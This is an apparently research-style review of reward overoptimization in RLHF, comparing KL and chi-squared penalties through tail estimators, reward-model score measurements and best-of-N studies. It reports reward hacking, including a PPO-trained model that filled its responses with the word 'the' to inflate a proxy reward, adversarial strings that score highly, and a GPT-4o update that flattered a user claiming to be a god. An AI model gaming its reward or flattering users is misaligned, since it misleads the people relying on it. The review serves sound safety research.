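Chi-squared has its largest theoretical advantage over KL when reward errors have heavy tails. The reward models measured so far mostly give scores that look light-tailed, which supports the critics of chi-squared. But researchers measured the scores rather than the errors in them, and sampling can't reach the very rare responses that strong optimization might find. In practice, most developers use the KL penalty, and many who train on checkable tasks use no penalty at all.

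### How to measure a tail

The Hill estimator is a standard tool for measuring how heavy a tail is. It takes the k largest values in a sample and compares them with the next largest value, x₀:

ξ = average of log(x/x₀) over the k largest values x.

For a power law with index a, this average is about 1/a at any cut-off, so an index of 3 gives 0.33. For a light tail, it shrinks towards zero as the cut-off rises. A standard normal distribution, for example, gives about 0.13 for its top 1 per cent and 0.08 for its top 0.1 per cent. Analysts therefore plot the estimate against k and look for a level stretch, which would indicate a power law. Hsu and colleagues explain that a small k leaves too few values for a precise estimate, while a large k includes values from the body of the distribution, where the power law doesn't hold.

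The estimator is poorly suited to reward models because it depends on where zero lies on the scale. A response that scores 2 against a cut-off of 1 contributes log 2, or 0.69. If a developer adds 10 to every score, the same response contributes log(12/11), or 0.09, even though the shape of the tail and the optimal policy have not changed.

Hsu and colleagues instead apply the estimator to 1/(1 − score), because their scores lie between 0 and 1. This measures how the scores cluster near the upper limit. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give ξ = 1, the same value as a power law with a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. A high ξ from this method is therefore not evidence of the unbounded errors in the proofs against KL.

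A probability plot is a simpler check. The analyst sorts the sample and plots each value against the value expected at that rank in a sample from a known distribution. Points on a straight line suggest that the sample follows that distribution. If the known distribution is exponential, a curve that bends downwards at the top indicates a lighter tail, and a curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a heavy one.

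### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues applied both methods to two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 2 7B generated after five random starting tokens.

The smaller model's scores on random sequences were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores on the Llama responses. For the latter, the Hill estimate never levelled off and the exponential plot bent downwards. These results suggest that both sets of scores have light tails.

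Starling's scores on random sequences gave ambiguous evidence of a heavy tail. They were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high cut-offs but fluctuated elsewhere. Since the top 1 per cent of an exponential distribution gives 0.18, 0.20 is weak evidence of a power law. Even if the tail did follow a power law, its index would be about 5, which a chi-squared penalty can withstand but a KL penalty cannot. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama responses because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a generator of random tokens.

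They also searched for high-scoring text directly. Their method, Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly replaces some of them, using the reward model's gradients to choose replacements that should raise the score. After 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens, the best string scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama.

Suppose a policy produces this string 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is then

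0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,340) ≈ 13.4 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues give the gain in average reward as 0.026, although the numbers printed in their formula give 0.019. Either gain is tiny for such a large divergence. For the same KL, a policy could sample only from the best one in 630,000 of Llama's responses. With the larger figure, producing the string improves the KL-penalized objective only if β is below about 0.002.

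However, the search selected text only for a high score, regardless of how likely the text was. The string it found has an average probability of about one in 24,000 per token, which is close to random noise for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Under a KL penalty, the danger comes from responses with a high score and only moderately low probability. A search that rewarded both score and probability would be a stronger test.

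### What a light-tailed sample leaves open

A sample of 16,000 responses cannot show that a tail is light enough for KL. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a related method that fits a curve to the n values above a cut-off, and gives the standard error of the fitted shape parameter ξ as (1 + ξ)/√n. The top 1 per cent of 16,000 responses contains 160 values, so the standard error for an exponential tail, where ξ is 0, is 0.08. A power law with an index of 7 or more has a ξ of at most 0.14 and could easily be mistaken for an exponential tail.

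A KL penalty would still fail with such a tail. Even a perfect estimate of ξ would not establish that KL is safe, because KL also fails with the lognormal distribution, whose ξ is zero in the limit, just as the normal's is. Chi-squared needs a tail index above 2, or a ξ below 0.5. An estimate near zero from 160 values is several standard errors below 0.5, so measurements like these can support the condition for chi-squared much better than the condition for KL, provided that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the sample.

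Reward errors can be heavy-tailed by definition without lowering true reward over the range that optimization reaches. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-N selection with a bounded true reward and independent errors. When the errors came from a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail of index 30, true reward was still rising at N = 512. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, it had already peaked and fallen. Finding no sign of a heavy tail in a large sample is therefore useful evidence about moderate optimization, even if the KL penalty could fail in theory.

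Stronger optimization depends on responses that a sample from the reference policy is unlikely to contain. If the policy produces an exploit with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is 1 − (1 − q)^n. It takes about 3/q responses to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

| Frequency of the exploit | Responses needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 16,000 responses |
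|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 80 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.6 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.0016 per cent |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 0.0000016 per cent |

Under a KL penalty, an exploit can become common even if the reference policy produces it only once in a billion responses. If all other responses score about the same, the optimal policy produces the exploit half the time once its score is about 21β higher than theirs, which is a gap of about 2.1 points at β = 0.1.

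That calculation describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,000 responses per step draws a million responses. If the policy did not change during the run, the chance of producing the exploit even once would be 0.1 per cent. Training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never produces, so an exploit this rare is a practical danger mainly if milder versions are more common and earn extra reward, which would let training approach it gradually.

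Kwa and colleagues built such a case. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model using PPO and adjusted the KL coefficient to hold the divergence near a target of 0.5. A reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxy reward added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The KL penalty therefore did not stop PPO from finding the heavy tail. But the error was artificial, and Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the rewards would have prevented the failure.

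### Scores are not errors

The theory is about the error X = U − V, but the measurements are of the proxy reward U. Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed U as a strong indication that X is also light-tailed. X and V could both be heavy-tailed and cancel out, but they consider this unusual.

It may be less unusual when the true reward has a long lower tail. Suppose a medical answer recommends a fatal dose in a confident and helpful tone, and the reward model gives it an ordinary score. U is unremarkable, but V is extremely low, so X is enormous. A plot of the scores would not reveal the problem. The traffic simulation in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments had an error of this kind.

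Training does not particularly favor such an answer if its score is ordinary, but the answer can become more common under either penalty if its score is slightly above average. A chi-squared limit still bounds the average damage when the error has finite variance, whereas a KL limit may not.

Developers can measure errors directly on tasks with checkable answers. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer's score equals its error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. Under their assumptions of a bounded true reward and independent errors, a slope that keeps steepening indicates that stronger selection will keep raising the true reward. A constant slope indicates that the true reward will plateau, and a slope that flattens towards zero indicates that it will eventually return to the reference level.

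### Newer reward models

Later work gives no clear sign that reward-model scores have become heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues state that widely used open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. They had to create heavy tails artificially to test a Rényi penalty against them.

The largest set of scores comes from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), which used six highly ranked reward models, including several from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The responses came from an existing dataset of mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, or 28.8 million in total. A set this size would almost certainly contain an exploit that appeared once in a million responses on every problem, but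 it would have only a 3 per cent chance of containing one that appeared once in a billion.

Yano and colleagues fitted extreme-value distributions to the scores for one language model on one set of mathematics problems and found a reasonable match. These distributions can have light, heavy or bounded tails, so the match alone doesn't show which kind the scores have.

Their comparison of right and wrong answers is more informative. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest scores then belong to wrong answers. Best-of-N selection improves at first and later gets worse, with the turn at roughly

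N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. With means of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, the turn comes at about 270,000 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2, and at about 7 if it is 1.5. Light tails on both sides are therefore compatible with severe overoptimization.

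Changing the divergence helps only moderately with this kind of error. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reference policy that is correct half the time, the KL optimum is correct 60 per cent of the time and the chi-squared optimum 65 per cent, each at its best coefficient. The limit for any policy that chooses by score alone is 69 per cent, whatever the divergence, though a more accurate reward model could raise it. Under both penalties, accuracy falls towards zero as β approaches zero.

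Gui and colleagues looked for failures among 13 learned reward models on five tasks, using public data with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in programming, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. Starling-7B was among the worst, and choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the rate of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues had found no clear evidence of a heavy tail in a Starling model of that size.

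The spread of the top scores did not predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on N. Gui and colleagues measured each predictor by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen combination that benefited above one that did not, for which guessing gives 0.5. The spread scored 0.36, ordinary ranking accuracy scored 0.97, and a measure of how often the top-scoring responses were correct scored 0.98. A developer who wants to know whether a reward model is safe to optimize learns much more from checking its top-scoring responses than from examining the shape of its scores.

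These newer studies scored individual answers, not agents that act over many steps. A simulator flaw or a huge financial return could produce much more extreme rewards for an agent, so light tails on chat and mathematics are weak evidence about agents. Pass/fail rewards have no tail, though models can still exploit the checker.

### The penalties in published recipes

Lambert describes KL as the most popular way to restrain RLHF in 2026. Many developers have also used KL indirectly, through DPO. He lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or its variants.

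The other tools Lambert describes supplement KL rather than replace it with another f-divergence. InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was also trained to predict ordinary text so that it would not lose other abilities. A variant of DPO adds a term that keeps the preferred answers likely. Lambert says many such additions appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next.

The larger change has been to drop the penalty, which lets the policy explore further from its starting point. Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the reasoning projects that removed it. He gives two reasons: training runs had become longer, and the rewards were less prone to overoptimization. The second reason is plausible for answers that a program can check reliably, but it is a judgement about the rewards, not a measurement of how removing the penalty affected reward hacking.

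Reinforcement learning restrains the policy somewhat even without a penalty, because it trains on responses that the current policy produces, which keeps each update fairly close to what the model already does. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this kind of training tended to find solutions closer to the original model, in KL divergence, than training on fixed examples did. That could explain why developers can do without an explicit penalty. But this restraint limits how quickly the policy changes, and the policy can still learn to exploit the reward if training runs long enough.

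Lambert also writes that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. The experiments by Gao and colleagues don't support this, since their penalized runs reached no higher gold reward than unpenalized runs at the same distance.

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so eager to agree that it encouraged a user who claimed to be a god. This failure does not look like a heavy-tail problem. Lambert suggests that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. If so, the error affected many ordinary responses, and a penalty aimed at rare outliers would probably not have corrected it.

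The training experiments that compare KL with chi-squared in language models, by Laidlaw, Huang, Xu and their colleagues, all used policies with roughly a billion parameters, and none tested a deployed system. KL's widespread use therefore shows that developers find it workable, but not that it prevents reward hacking better than chi-squared would.
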